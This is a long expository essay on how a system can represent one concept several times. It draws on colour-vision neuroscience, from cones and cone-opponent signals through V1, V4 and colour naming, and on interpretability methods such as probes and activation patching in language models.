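# Several representations of one concept in a single system, and how to find the one that matters

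## What does it mean for one system to represent the same thing several times?

When a person looks at a ripe banana and says "yellow", their brain goes through many states that carry information about the banana's colour, and a scientist could reasonably call several of them the representation of that colour. The same problem arises with artificial neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting the strengths of a very large number of simple connections. A researcher who looks inside one for its representation of a colour, a number or a sentiment may find several, in different places and forms.

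A representation, as the word is used here, is an internal state that carries information about something and is available to later processing as standing for it. Both halves of the definition matter. Sunburnt skin carries information about yesterday's weather, but nothing in the body treats it as standing for the weather. (What exactly the second half requires is a matter of dispute among philosophers.) For the banana, the candidates include:

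- the responses of the cones, the light-sensitive cells that the eye uses in daylight, which come in three types;
- cone-opponent signals, which are differences between those responses, such as L − M, the long-wavelength cones minus the medium-wavelength ones;
- a hue, which varies with how yellow, red, green or blue the fruit looks;
- an estimate of the colour of the skin itself, apart from the colour of the light falling on it;
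- the category yellow, which puts bananas together with lemons;
- the word "yellow", ready for speech;
- the knowledge that ripe bananas are yellow, which the person has with eyes shut.

These states do not vary together. A ripe banana sends very different light to the eye in midday sun than on a cloudy late afternoon (Allred and Brainard, 2009). The cone responses therefore differ a good deal between the two occasions, while an estimate of the banana's own colour should stay about the same. When it does, the person has colour constancy, meaning that the surface seems to keep its colour although the light on it has changed. The spacing of colours also differs between states. *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding* notes that yellow takes up only a narrow range of cone-opponent signals while green and purple each take up a wide one, so a small change in those signals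 can cross all of yellow while a larger one can stay within green. The pattern of distances between the representations of different items is called their similarity structure, and it is one way to tell two representations of colour apart.

### What carries a representation, and what it is about

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that carries the content, such as the firing rates of a group of neurons. The content is what the vehicle is about, such as the yellowness of a banana. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an online essay by a philosopher, shows how easily the two are confused in research on neural networks, where the usual word is "feature". One well-known paper on image classifiers uses "features" for curve detectors inside the network and, a few pages later, for the heads of dogs in the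 picture. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction and use it to separate the question of which contents a model learns to represent from the question of which internal states are the vehicles for them.

In these terms, a system that represents the same thing several times has several vehicles for one content. Few items on the banana list strictly meet this definition. The cone responses are about the light arriving at the retina, the surface estimate is about the skin, and the category is about a whole class of colours. But all of them vary with the banana's colour, so an experimenter who varies that colour and looks for internal changes will find them all. The looser reading, which counts them all as representations of the colour, therefore matches what researchers encounter.

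The vehicles can also differ in form. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues against looking for a single vehicle or a single format in a neural network. On this account, a language model carries some content in directions in its space of internal states and other content in the distances between states, which the model has a specific operation for computing. Some of its codes, such as certain ways of numbering word-pieces, have no structural relation to what they stand for. The argument is conceptual and based on how these networks are built, so it makes multiple vehicles likely but doesn't show how many a given model has for a given concept.

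### Four ways for two representations to be related

Suppose a researcher finds two internal states that both vary with the colour of the banana. They might be two steps of a cascade, a sequence of representations of one quantity in which the system computes each from the one before. Early colour vision works this way. Cone responses feed the cone-opponent signals, and hue comes from those, though *Pattern forming mechanisms of color vision* reports no consensus on how or where the brain computes hue.

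Two representations of the same thing might instead be parallel, meaning that the system computes neither from the other. Seen colour and remembered colour are a plausible case. *Clinical and structural disconnectome evaluation in a case of optic aphasia* (Veronelli, Bonandrini and colleagues, 2024) describes AA, an 81-year-old woman whose stroke damaged the left rear of her brain. She scored only 17 out of 30 at naming colours she saw, but 40 out of 40 on a test of the usual colours of objects. She could apparently recall a banana's colour without using whatever step the stroke had damaged. This evidence comes from one patient and an object-colour test made up for the study. It also concerns only how she reached the answer when asked, since she presumably learned what colour bananas are by looking at them.

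A system can also build a representation for a particular task. *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, a conference abstract, reports both task-specific and task-independent representations of colour in the same people. In and around hV4, a colour-sensitive area of the visual cortex, activity patterns followed the similarity of hues whatever the task. In some frontal and parietal areas, the patterns depended on the task as well as the hue, and those areas showed no selectivity for colour when people just looked at colours. A task-specific representation may be the last step of a cascade that begins with one shared across tasks, so these arrangements can overlap.

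The remaining possibility is that the later state is an unchanged copy of the earlier one, so the researcher has found the same representation in two places. This matters because the design of the networks behind today's language models makes such copies common.

### Layers, directions and the tools for studying them

Those networks are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of processing steps called layers. Early layers are near the input and late layers are near the output. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

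A layer in a transformer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. If x is the vector before a layer and f(x) is what the layer computes, the next layer receives

x + f(x).

Each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, but that does no processing itself. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do this. So if layer 10 writes a colour into the stream, a researcher may well find the colour at layer 20 even though the layers in between did nothing with it.

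The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, so it has room for many concepts at once. A common hypothesis is that a concept has a direction, a line in this space along which its value varies. To read off the value, we multiply the entries of x by the matching entries of v, a vector of length 1 that points along the line, and add up the products. The result, written v · x, is a single number. If a model had a direction for yellowness, a sentence about lemons would give a higher number than one about limes.

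Researchers usually find such a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts the concept from the network's internal activations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods, describes how to do this layer by layer. The researcher runs labelled inputs through the model, stores the residual stream at each layer, trains probes on the stored states, and looks for the layer where they perform best. A concept is decodable at a layer if a probe can recover it there, but the model may not use it at that layer.

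Whether the model uses a state depends on its readout, the later part of the system that takes a representation as input and acts on it. Researchers test this by intervening on the model. In ablation, they remove a component or a direction and see what changes in the output. For example, they can remove the direction v by replacing x with x − (v · x)v, which sets the value along v to zero and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

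Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the activation from another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on that sentence and stores one component's activation, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris", the component carried information about the location that later layers used. The same operation works on a single direction v, taking the value v · x from the first sentence and everything else from the second.

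### A system small enough to work out by hand

Replace the banana with grey cards, so that colour comes down to one number. Let I be the strength of the illumination and R the card's reflectance, the fraction of light that it sends back. The light reaching the eye is

L = I × R.

Here L stands for light, not for the long-wavelength cones. Suppose a system handles this in three successive stages. Stage 1 holds L. Stage 2 holds R, which it computes as L / I. Stage 3 holds "light surface" if R is greater than 0.5 and "dark surface" otherwise. A researcher who does not know how the system works tests four cards, first with I = 100 and later with I = 50.

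| R (stage 2) | Stage 3 | L at I = 100 | Is L above 50? | L at I = 50 | Is L above 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | dark | 20 | no | 10 | no |
| 0.4 | dark | 40 | no | 20 | no |
| 0.6 | light | 60 | yes | 30 | no |
| 0.8 | light | 80 | yes | 40 | no |

In the bright light, L is R multiplied by 100. A probe that thresholds stage 1 at 50 matches stage 3 on every card, and so does a probe that thresholds stage 2 at 0.5. All three stages predict the system's answer perfectly, so we can't use the scores to choose among them.

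In the dim light, the threshold of 50 classifies every card as dark and gets two of the four wrong, while stages 2 and 3 are unchanged. Lowering the threshold to 25 would sort the dim cards correctly but would misclassify the 0.4 card as light under bright illumination. No rule based on L alone can handle both sets, because L = 40 comes from both the 0.4 card in bright light and the 0.8 card in dim light, and the correct answers differ. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in ordinary scenes. NYU's *Perception 30 Lecture Notes* point out that black paper outdoors in sunshine sends more light to the eye than white paper indoors.

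Patching depends on the choice of inputs in the same way. If the source is the 0.8 card in bright light and the target is the 0.2 card in bright light, copying any of the three stages flips the answer to "light", because all three lie on the path to the answer. Copying stage 1, for example, gives the target L = 80, which leads to R = 0.8 and then to "light". This pair therefore can't distinguish stage 1 from stage 2. A pair that can has the 0.8 card in dim light as the source and the 0.4 card in bright light as the target. Both have L = 40, so copying stage 1 changes nothing, whereas copying stage 2 flips the answer from "dark" to "light".

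In the example, stage 2 is given the illumination, I, but an eye receives only the product, L. As McCourt, Blakeslee and Padmanabhan (2013) explain in *Lighting direction and visual field modulate perceived intensity of illumination*, countless pairs of I and R give the same L, so a visual system needs further information or assumptions to recover either. It is also unclear whether people estimate the illumination and then divide by it. In *The effect of illumination cues on color constancy*, Virtanen, Olkkonen and Saarela (2025) showed nine observers computer-rendered scenes in which a change of lighting and a change of surface could alter the light from the central object in exactly the same way. Changes of lighting biased the observers' judgements of the surface, but judging the surface correctly did not fully depend on judging the lighting correctly, which is hard to reconcile with a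 strict two-step calculation. Stage 2 is best taken as a stand-in for whatever process makes the surface estimate independent of the light.

### "Where is the concept?"

The question of where this small system represents the lightness of a card can be read in three slightly different ways, each with its own correct answer. Information about the card first enters at stage 1. Stage 2 is the earliest state that depends on the card and not on the lamp. At stage 3, the verdict exists in the form required for the output.

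Researchers who study language models often pick the single layer where a concept is easiest to separate and treat the direction found there as the model's representation of it. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, objects that this captures only one point in a process. Across 35 models and seven concepts, Henry found that separability often peaked at more than one depth. These extra peaks are a reason to look further but don't yet prove that there are several representations, because the work is a preprint by one independent researcher, its second version retracts some claims of the first, and its prediction about the best depth for intervening failed. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) draws on other studies to make a compatible point, that language models encode many relations across their intermediate layers, so an analysis of any one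 layer captures only a small part of what they can represent. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) observes that much work on steering models assumes one stable direction per concept, but its own results suggest that the representations shift with context while the relations among them stay the same.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a "One True Decomposition" and think the best way to divide it up depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control. They may be right, but which state a model relies on for a particular task is still a factual question, with better and worse answers. The practical problem is that "where is the concept?" may have several true answers, and a method may return one without indicating which. The researcher who tested the cards only in bright light and settled on stage 1 would have found a state that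 does carry the card's lightness under that lamp, but would have had no sign that there were two more.

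## How does the visual system re-represent colour from eye to cortex?

Colour is a good place to look for a cascade in a real brain, because physiologists can record from several of its steps and compare them. Most of the recordings come from macaque monkeys, which detect small colour differences about as well as people do. The steps in the eye are well understood, but from the primary visual cortex onwards, researchers disagree about what each area contributes and, to some extent, about what would count as finding a representation of hue there.

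### From three cone responses to cone-opponent signals

The cones reduce a light's spectrum, its intensity at every wavelength, to three numbers, L, M and S. Each cone type responds to a broad range of wavelengths, so a single cone gives the same response to a dim light near its peak sensitivity as to a brighter light away from it. The visual system can therefore detect colour only by comparing responses across cone types. Two lights with different spectra look identical if they produce the same three responses, and no later step can distinguish them.

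Some retinal cells then compute differences between cone signals, chiefly L − M and S − (L + M), while others carry the sum L + M, which roughly tracks luminance (light intensity weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength). These signals travel to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the part of the thalamus that relays them to the cortex. LGN cells have the same cone-opponent properties as the retinal cells that feed them.

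Taken together, these signals discard nothing. Suppose that the retina weights the cones equally and sends A = L + M, B = L − M and C = S − (L + M). Then

L = (A + B) / 2, M = (A − B) / 2, S = C + A,

so a later step could get all three cone responses back. (Real neurons use other weights and add noise, but the principle holds.) What changes is how easy the information is to read. The L and M cones have heavily overlapping sensitivities, so they respond alike to most lights. If one light gives L = 100 and M = 90 and another gives L = 90 and M = 100, each cone's response changes by only about a tenth, but L − M goes from +10 to −10. A neuron that receives this signal needs only its sign.

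### Two different codes called "opponent"

The word "opponent" has an older use in Ewald Hering's theory of colour experience. He argued that colour experience rests on opposed pairs, red against green and blue against yellow, because nothing looks reddish and greenish at once. These four colours are the unique hues. Unique yellow, for example, is a yellow with no trace of red or green. When physiologists found opponent cells in the LGN, they at first thought these cells were Hering's mechanism.

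The axes are different. A light that varies only in L − M runs from pinkish red to bluish green, and one that varies only in the S cones runs from violet to lime. *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Bohon, Hermann and colleagues, 2016) gives angles for both sets of colours in CIELUV, a standard colour space designed to make equal distances look equally different. Subtracting these angles gives the gaps between the two sets.

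| Unique hue | Angle | Nearest cone-opponent pole | Angle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 14° | reddish (L up, M down) | 353° | 21° |
| yellow | 70° | lime (S down) | 100° | 30° |
| green | 139° | bluish green (M up, L down) | 173° | 34° |
| blue | 238° | lavender (S up) | 280° | 42° |

People differ a good deal in where they place the unique hues, so the pattern matters more than the exact angles between them. The two poles of each cone-opponent axis are exactly 180° apart, while unique red and unique green are only 125° apart. No straight line through grey passes through both unique red and unique green, so no rotation of the cone-opponent axes can turn them into Hering's axes. It therefore helps to call L − M and S − (L + M) "cone-opponent", and red–green and blue–yellow "colour-opponent".

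In the three-stage model, which vision scientists built from people's colour judgements, cone responses feed cone-opponent signals, which then combine in four ways to produce red, yellow, green and blue. Li, Garg and colleagues (2022) set out the combinations in *Cone opponent functional domains in primary visual cortex*: red comes from L and S increases, yellow from an L increase with an S decrease, green from an M increase with an S decrease, and blue from M and S increases. On the CIELUV angles above, red falls slightly on the S-decrease side, so the rule for red looks less secure than the other three.

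### Mixing the two signals in the primary visual cortex

The L − M and S signals from the LGN arrive in different layers of the primary visual cortex, V1. According to Li and colleagues, V1 is therefore the first place where cells can combine them.

Let x be the L − M signal and y the S − (L + M) signal, both measured from a neutral grey. Each colour of a given luminance is then a point (x, y). Its angle around the grey point gives a rough hue, with 0° for the reddish pole of L − M and 90° for the violet pole of S, and its distance from grey gives the strength of the colour. (This is the plane of DKL space, which takes its name from Derrington, Krauskopf and Lennie.) A cell that adds the two signals with weights cos φ and sin φ gives the response

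x cos φ + y sin φ,

which is largest for colours at angle φ. With φ = 0° the cell is an ordinary L − M cell. With φ = 45° it responds most to magenta, a colour at which neither kind of LGN cell peaks. A population of cells with many values of φ discards nothing that x and y contained. It spreads two numbers over many cells, so that a later neuron can find out whether a colour is near magenta by listening to one small group.

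Li and colleagues looked for such mixing in seven anaesthetised macaques. They mapped V1 with intrinsic signal imaging, which detects changes in light reflected from the brain's surface as blood near active cells loses oxygen, and recorded single neurons with two-photon calcium imaging. Each stimulus changed the response of only one cone type. Patches of cortex that responded to L increases coincided with patches that responded to M decreases, and vice versa. In a typical comparison, 84% of the pixels had opposite signs for L and M. The patches for S increases and decreases overlapped with both kinds about equally, so all four combinations in the three-stage model are available.

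That even overlap is only weak support for the model, because patches placed independently would also overlap evenly. The cells' responses are better evidence. Where L-increase patches met S-increase patches, the hues that produced the strongest response shifted towards violet, as the sum above predicts. In some places the patches formed pinwheels, with the most effective hue changing steadily around a central point.

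But the shifts were small. Only 138 of 6,658 neurons, or 2%, responded most to the two pure S directions, compared with about 17% if preferences were spread evenly over the 12 hues tested. Human colour judgements imply that L − M signals have about 2.5 times the influence of S signals, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance in their V1 cells looks much larger. But they recorded only from the uppermost part of the cortex, and cells further down receive S signals directly from the LGN.

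### From V1 to V4 and the inferior temporal cortex

In a second imaging study, *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed three anaesthetised macaques eight hues from DKL space. They used intrinsic signal imaging to compare V1, V2 and V4, an area further along the visual pathway. All three areas contained small domains that responded more to a particular hue than to grey, averaging 84 micrometres across in V1, 183 in V2 and 195 in V4. In V1 the domains for violet, the S-increase direction, were smaller than those for every other hue. They were still small in V2, but in V4 their size did not differ significantly from that of the rest.

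Du and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to identify the hue from the pattern of activity. It did better on V4 than on V1 in every hemisphere. From V1, the reddish pole of L − M was the only hue it could identify above chance in all hemispheres. From V2, it could identify every hue but violet, and from V4 all eight. Hue may become easier to read out along the pathway, but Du and colleagues point out that smaller domains also produce weaker and more blurred optical signals. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the imaging rather than from the signals available to other neurons.

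Recordings from single cells avoid that problem. Bohon and colleagues recorded from two awake macaques that kept their eyes on a spot while bars in 45 hues appeared at three levels of luminance. They analysed 300 cells from "globs", millimetre-sized patches of V4 and the neighbouring posterior inferior temporal cortex that respond strongly to colour, and 181 cells from the tissue between globs. A cell that simply adds cone signals has a tuning width of 180°, measured halfway between its lowest and highest response. Depending on the luminance, the median width was 84° to 104° for glob cells and 120° to 125° for cells between globs.

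Multiplication can produce such narrow tuning, but addition can't, because a weighted sum of x and y always has the same broad curve. For colours of equal strength, with x = cos θ and y = sin θ, the sum x + y peaks at θ = 45° and has a width of 180°. The product xy, with negative inputs set to zero, also peaks at 45° but has a width of only 60°. *Multiplicative modulations enhance diversity of hue-selective cells* (Mehrani, Mouraviev and Tsotsos, 2020) describes a computer model of the pathway from LGN to V4 in which some V2 cells multiply in this way. These cells had narrower tuning than the model's other V2 cells, and only they and the V4 cells had peaks close to unique green and unique blue. The model shows that multiplication would be enough to produce these results, but not that real V2 cells multiply their inputs.

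Hue is easy to read from glob cells, whatever the luminance. A cell's best hue at one luminance predicted its best hue at another (correlations of 0.90 and 0.91), and a classifier trained to separate two hues at two luminance levels could still separate them at a third. A classifier could also read luminance from the same population with more than 89% accuracy. Bohon and colleagues think the brain may use this luminance information to distinguish orange from brown, which have the same hue at different luminances.

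Bohon and colleagues also computed how differently the glob cells responded to each pair of hues and compared these differences with the distances between hue angles in CIELUV. The correlation was 0.68 to 0.72 for glob cells and 0.43 to 0.56 for cells outside the globs. A simulated population of LGN cells did better than either, at 0.83 to 0.96. The simulated cells had the advantage of being free of noise, but the result still makes sense, because the plane of x and y already contains the colours in a circle and in the right order, so broad cone-opponent cells are enough to reproduce that order. A match with perceived similarity therefore can't by itself show that an area has built a new representation of hue. The narrow tuning of glob cells is a better sign of a change, and Bohon and colleagues describe these cells as reading out a colour space that the LGN already holds.

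### Does hue begin in V1 or later?

Evidence from humans, as well as V1's mixed cells, supports those who favour V1. Kaneko, Kuriki and Andersen (2020), in *Steady-State Visual Evoked Potentials Elicited from Early Visual Cortex*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 people and analysed the data from 16. The participants watched a checkerboard flicker five times a second while its colour moved smoothly around the hue circle over 24 seconds. If the signal came only from cone-opponent cells, a plot of its strength against hue should be symmetrical about the two cone-opponent axes. Instead, the plot was an ellipse tilted by 16° to 28° towards the line between lime and magenta.

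Kaneko and colleagues then fitted several models to the part of the response that grew with colour strength. A cone-opponent model accounted for 91.3% of the pattern and a perceptual model for 80.7%. A mixture of the two reached 94.4%, with 59% of the weight on the perceptual part, and remained the best model after a penalty for its extra parameters. They conclude that mechanisms related to perceived colour dominate the response.

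This seems a little strong, given that the cone-opponent model alone beat the perceptual model alone by a wide margin. The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because the cone-opponent model could adjust its proportions while the perceptual model had a fixed shape. The perceptual model also used chroma from the Munsell system, a set of colour samples arranged by appearance. Chroma measures how vivid a colour looks, which is related to hue but isn't the same thing, so the tilt is evidence that activity in early visual cortex follows perceived vividness. The delay of the response followed the cone-opponent axes closely, with responses to S colours about 16 milliseconds slower than responses to L − M colours. The claim that the signals come mainly from V1 is an inference from their position on the scalp and from earlier studies.

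The case for a later origin rests on how the whole population of cells represents colour, not on whether some cells mix signals. Bohon and colleagues cite human brain imaging in which the similarity structure of colours in V1 did not match perceived similarity, while the structure in human V4 and a neighbouring area matched it more closely. The weak S signals in macaque V1 fit this view. However, Kaneko and colleagues describe another human imaging study that found responses specific to intermediate hues from V1 through V4.

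Much of the disagreement about where hue begins comes from using different criteria. If hue begins where single cells respond best to colours between the cone-opponent axes, it begins in V1, and Li and colleagues have good evidence for that. If it begins where a population of cells covers all hues about evenly, which is a stricter criterion, the macaque data place it in V4. Li and colleagues expect V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex to process the signals further before they match perception. It is still unclear whether those areas build something new or mostly amplify the S-cone signals that V1 already mixes in too weakly.

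Researchers have not agreed on where the brain represents the unique hues (red, green, blue and yellow). An earlier analysis of the glob recordings suggested that the cells favoured these hues, but critics replied that the most vivid colours on the monitor could have produced the same bias. Bohon and colleagues allowed for vividness and found that a model with a nearly uniform spread of hues fitted the cells best, though it left about half of the variation unexplained. They suspect that the special status of the unique hues owes more to behaviour and language than to the wiring of early colour vision.

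### From signals to colour names

People can distinguish nearly two million colours but can recall names for only about 30, and 11 of those may be common to most languages. In *NICE*, Parraga and Akbarinia (2016) model this reduction from colours to names. Most earlier models relied on the best examples of each colour and on guesses about where the boundaries fell between them. Parraga and Akbarinia measured the boundaries directly. Participants saw a coloured square above two colour names, such as the names of neighbouring hues, and adjusted the square until its colour was midway between them. They did this at six levels of lightness. For the boundaries of grey, participants adjusted only the strength of the colour.

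When Parraga and Akbarinia plotted the settings in a space of cone-opponent signals and luminance, the boundaries of nine categories formed ellipsoids, which are roughly stretched or flattened balls. They found this suggestive because earlier recordings had identified V1 neurons whose response stays constant over an ellipsoid in a similar space. Such a neuron, or a small network of them, could in principle signal whether a colour is inside a category.

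In the simplest case, where the ellipsoid lines up with the axes of the space, a colour (x, y, z) belongs to the category if

((x − x₀)/a)² + ((y − y₀)/b)² + ((z − z₀)/c)² < 1.

Here z is luminance, (x₀, y₀, z₀) is the centre of the category, and a, b and c are its half-widths. Suppose that x₀ = 0.4 and a = 0.3 (invented numbers), and consider colours that match the centre in y and z. Colours at x = 0.12 and x = 0.68 both give 0.87 and are inside, while a colour at x = 0.72 gives 1.14 and is outside. The first two get the same name although they are much farther apart than the last two, which get different names. The category discards a colour's position within the ellipsoid, but it gives a speaker or a memory system a single stable answer for many different colours.

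Parraga and Akbarinia report that their model labelled the colours in test images better than existing algorithms did, but their evidence is behavioural and doesn't show where in the brain the computation happens. Other studies have found that people can sort colours without using words and that infants group some colours together before they can speak. Parraga and Akbarinia infer from this that one stage of colour categorisation doesn't depend on language. They say its exact site is unknown, but that growing evidence from physiology and brain imaging points to V1.

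The model also gives a reason to doubt that the brain computes hue before category, because it derives categories directly from cone-opponent signals, without hue-tuned cells like those in V4. If the brain does the same, it derives hue and category separately from those signals, and a person could name a colour without using the V4 representation. We can't tell whether it does from the boundaries people set, because a system that computed hue first and then divided the hues into categories could produce the same boundaries.

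## Do different colour judgements use different representations?

Comparing tasks gives researchers more evidence than category boundaries alone. If two judgements about the same colours follow different similarity structures, or if an injury removes the ability to make one but not the other, they may use different representations. Most of the research uses some version of five tasks, each of which requires a minimum amount of processing.

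| Task | Example | Earliest state that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| discrimination | Are these two patches exactly the same? | cone-opponent signals |
| matching across lights | Is this the same paper now that the lamp has changed? | an estimate of the surface |
| sorting | Do these two colours belong together? | hue, or a category |
| naming | What do you call this colour? | a category linked to a word |
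| recall | What colour is a ripe banana? | stored knowledge, with no colour in view |

People may use representations from later in processing than a task requires. Someone comparing two patches to see whether they differ might notice that one looks green and the other blue, and so use colour categories to tell them apart.

### Judging a surface when the light changes

Weiss, Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2017), in *Determinants of Colour Constancy and the Blue Bias*, showed people a grid of coloured squares under 41 simulated lamps, one neutral and 40 coloured. The researchers chose the surfaces so that the central square always sent the same grey light to the eye. The square looked grey under the neutral lamp but reddish under a greenish lamp, because a surface that reflects grey light under a greenish lamp must itself be reddish. Thirty German speakers named the square's colour under each lamp,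 and the boundaries between colour names fell at much the same hues as for plain coloured patches.

The cone responses to the square never changed, so the names can't depend on those responses alone. The visual system must also take the surroundings into account, although it might be enough to compare the square with its neighbours, without explicitly estimating the lamp's light.

In a second experiment, Weiss and colleagues measured colour constancy by having people adjust a patch until it looked grey. Constancy was perfect on average under bluish daylight and fell as the lamp's hue moved away from it. Apart from a general bias towards blue, these differences in constancy were unrelated to how well people detected colours or discriminated between lights of the same hues. Different factors therefore apparently limit constancy and discrimination.

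Unexpectedly, constancy was best for the lamps whose colour names people agreed on least. Naming agreement and the blue bias together accounted for over 68% of the variation in the settings. This doesn't necessarily mean that constancy depends on names, because bluish lamps sometimes look colourless, which would make people disagree about their names and also make the lamps easier to discount.

### How naming spaces the colours

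Griffin and Mylonas (2019), in *Categorical colour geometry*, built a map of colour from names alone. About 1,000 English speakers each typed whatever names they liked for 20 patches, drawn from a set of 600. On the resulting map, two colours are close if people give them the same names in similar proportions. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of people who give each name to one colour, and q₁, q₂ and so on the shares for a neighbouring colour. The distance between them is

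arccos(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …).

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and π/2, or about 1.57, if the colours have no names in common. Griffin and Mylonas call a distance of π/2 one grain. Suppose everyone calls one colour blue, while 90% call its neighbour blue and 10% call it turquoise. The distance between them is arccos(√0.9) = 0.32, about a fifth of a grain. If instead 45% call the first colour blue and 55% call it turquoise, and these shares are reversed for its neighbour, the distance is only 0.10. In both cases 10% of people change their answer, but a name that nobody used before is better evidence that the colour has changed. For colours further apart, Griffin and Mylonas add up the small steps along the shortest path.

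By this measure, the range of colours a screen can show contains about 27 distinct naming regions. Griffin and Mylonas compare this with earlier estimates of roughly 10 million colours that people can just tell apart and 1,436 regions from a matching task. In that task, people adjusted one patch until it looked the same as another nearby patch under the same light, so it does not test constancy. On average, a naming region contains about 50 matching regions, each containing about 7,000 discriminable colours.

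We can learn little about representations from the counts alone, because each task has its own unit. The shape of the map is more informative. Griffin and Mylonas compared it with CIE2000, a standard formula for small visible differences between colours, after adjusting for overall scale. For 95% of small steps, the naming distance was between 60% and 168% of the CIE2000 distance. Relative to CIE2000, naming distances tended to be larger in the warm and light regions and smaller in the cool and dark ones.

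The difference between CIE2000 and the naming map is real but fairly modest. CIE2000 is the second revision of an older formula, and the first revision changed the distances more than replacing CIE2000 with the naming map would. Both revisions also brought the formula closer to the naming map. The map also describes a population, not one person. People who saw a patch twice gave it the same name only 39% of the time, and two different people agreed on a name 15% of the time, so part of the map's structure comes from disagreement between speakers. Even a perfect map of one person's naming could differ from that person's discrimination when both tasks use the same hue code, because names leave out most differences within a category.

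### The same colours with two different questions

In *The Categorisation of Non-Categorical Colours*, Cropper, Kvansakul and Little (2013) had three observers make two kinds of judgement about the same 220 colours. The colours came from a circle in cone-opponent space, and most were poor examples of any colour name. The observers, who each spent about 60 hours on the experiment, saw the colours in pairs, one colour after the other. In some blocks they reported whether the two colours were physically identical, and in others whether they would put them in the same category. Cropper and colleagues did not define "category", to discourage observers from using learned names.

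Each observer accepted a narrow range of colours as identical, and the width of this range was fairly even around the circle. The range that an observer put in one category was wider, often lopsided, and different for each person. Discrimination was no better at the edges of a person's categories than inside them. We would expect it to be better at the edges if categories had reshaped the code that people use for discrimination.

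It is tempting to conclude that the two tasks read from different representations, but Cropper and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. In their model, the similarity of two colours a distance d apart is

s = e^(−cd),

where c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. In a simplified version, the observer answers "same" whenever s is above a criterion k. Take c = 1. With a strict criterion of k = 0.8, the answer is "same" up to a distance of 0.22, and with a lax one of k = 0.3, up to 1.20. One representation thus gives a narrow range for "identical" and a wide one for "same category", depending only on how much similarity the question demands.

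The criterion accounted for most of the difference between the tasks. Three observers, each tested at two display times, gave six sets of data. For three of those sets, the best version of the model changed the criterion with the task but kept the same similarity function. The other three also needed a small change in the similarity function. The model sometimes predicted a category that was lopsided in the wrong direction, so people's categories probably depend on something besides the similarity of the two colours in front of them. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to infer a second representation just because a second question gets different answers.

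### What a naming task does to visual cortex

Brain imaging avoids part of this problem because it can compare the similarity structure of activity patterns before anyone makes a decision. Activity in human V4 matches perceived colour similarity more closely than activity in V1 does, but Brouwer (2009) found that a classifier could identify colours most accurately from V1. V1 activity may therefore be good for telling colours apart but poor for judging how similar they are. Du and colleagues, using optical imaging in macaques, classified colours most accurately from V4, so classification accuracy may depend on the recording method as much as on the brain area.

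Brouwer and Heeger (2013), in *Categorical Clustering of the Neural Representation of Color*, scanned people who looked at 12 colours and either named them or did another task that drew their attention away. During naming, two colours from the same category produced more similar patterns of activity in the visual areas V4 and VO1 than two colours from different categories. When attention was elsewhere, activity in these areas did not cluster by category.

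One explanation is that naming a colour temporarily changes the responses of the same cells that encode hue, so it doesn't need a separate representation. *Population Code Dynamics in Categorical Perception* describes a model in which signals from higher areas strengthen the response of hue-tuned units, especially those that prefer hues near the centre of a category. This uneven boost pulls colours within a category together, whereas strengthening every unit by the same factor wouldn't change the relative distances between colours.

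Brouwer and Heeger changed attention and naming at the same time, so the clustering may not come from naming itself. Some evidence also counts against a special role for naming. *Cortical Representation of Colors During Hue-Scaling and Color-Categorizing Tasks*, a conference abstract, applied Brouwer and Heeger's clustering index to two tasks and found more clustering in early visual areas when people judged the appearance of a hue than when they assigned it to a category. Hue scaling usually means reporting how much red, yellow, green or blue a colour contains, so it may involve categories too. *Colour categories are reflected in sensory stages of colour perception* reports an early electrical response that reflected colour categories even when people did not need to attend to the colours. It also notes several imaging studies in which passive viewing produced no category effect in visual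 cortex. The task can probably change the similarity structure of an area, but which tasks do so, and where, is still in dispute.

### What patients can still do

In *Color Categorization Independent of Color Naming* (2019), Siuda-Krzywicka, Witzel and colleagues tested RDS, a 54-year-old man who had trouble naming colours after a stroke. The stroke had destroyed the colour-sensitive areas on the left side of his brain and functionally disconnected those on the right from his language areas. He correctly named 83% of black, white and grey patches but only 34% of chromatic ones, compared with 93% of chromatic ones for similar people without brain damage.

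Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues tested sorting without words by showing him two discs, each divided into two colours, and asking which disc had two colours from the same category. In a second task with the same discs, he heard a colour name and chose the disc that contained that colour.

| Task (chromatic colours) | RDS | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| naming a patch | 34% | 93% |
| finding a named colour | 76% | 99% |
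| sorting without names | 80% | 90% |

The controls found sorting harder than finding a named colour, while RDS did slightly better at sorting. A general loss of ability would have hurt the harder task more, so it can't explain his results. His success with a name on a given trial also didn't predict his success at sorting the same colours, which suggests that he wasn't silently using the names he had left. He might have solved some trials by picking the disc whose colours looked more alike, without using categories. Even so, the case is good evidence that an adult can sort colours without being able to name them.

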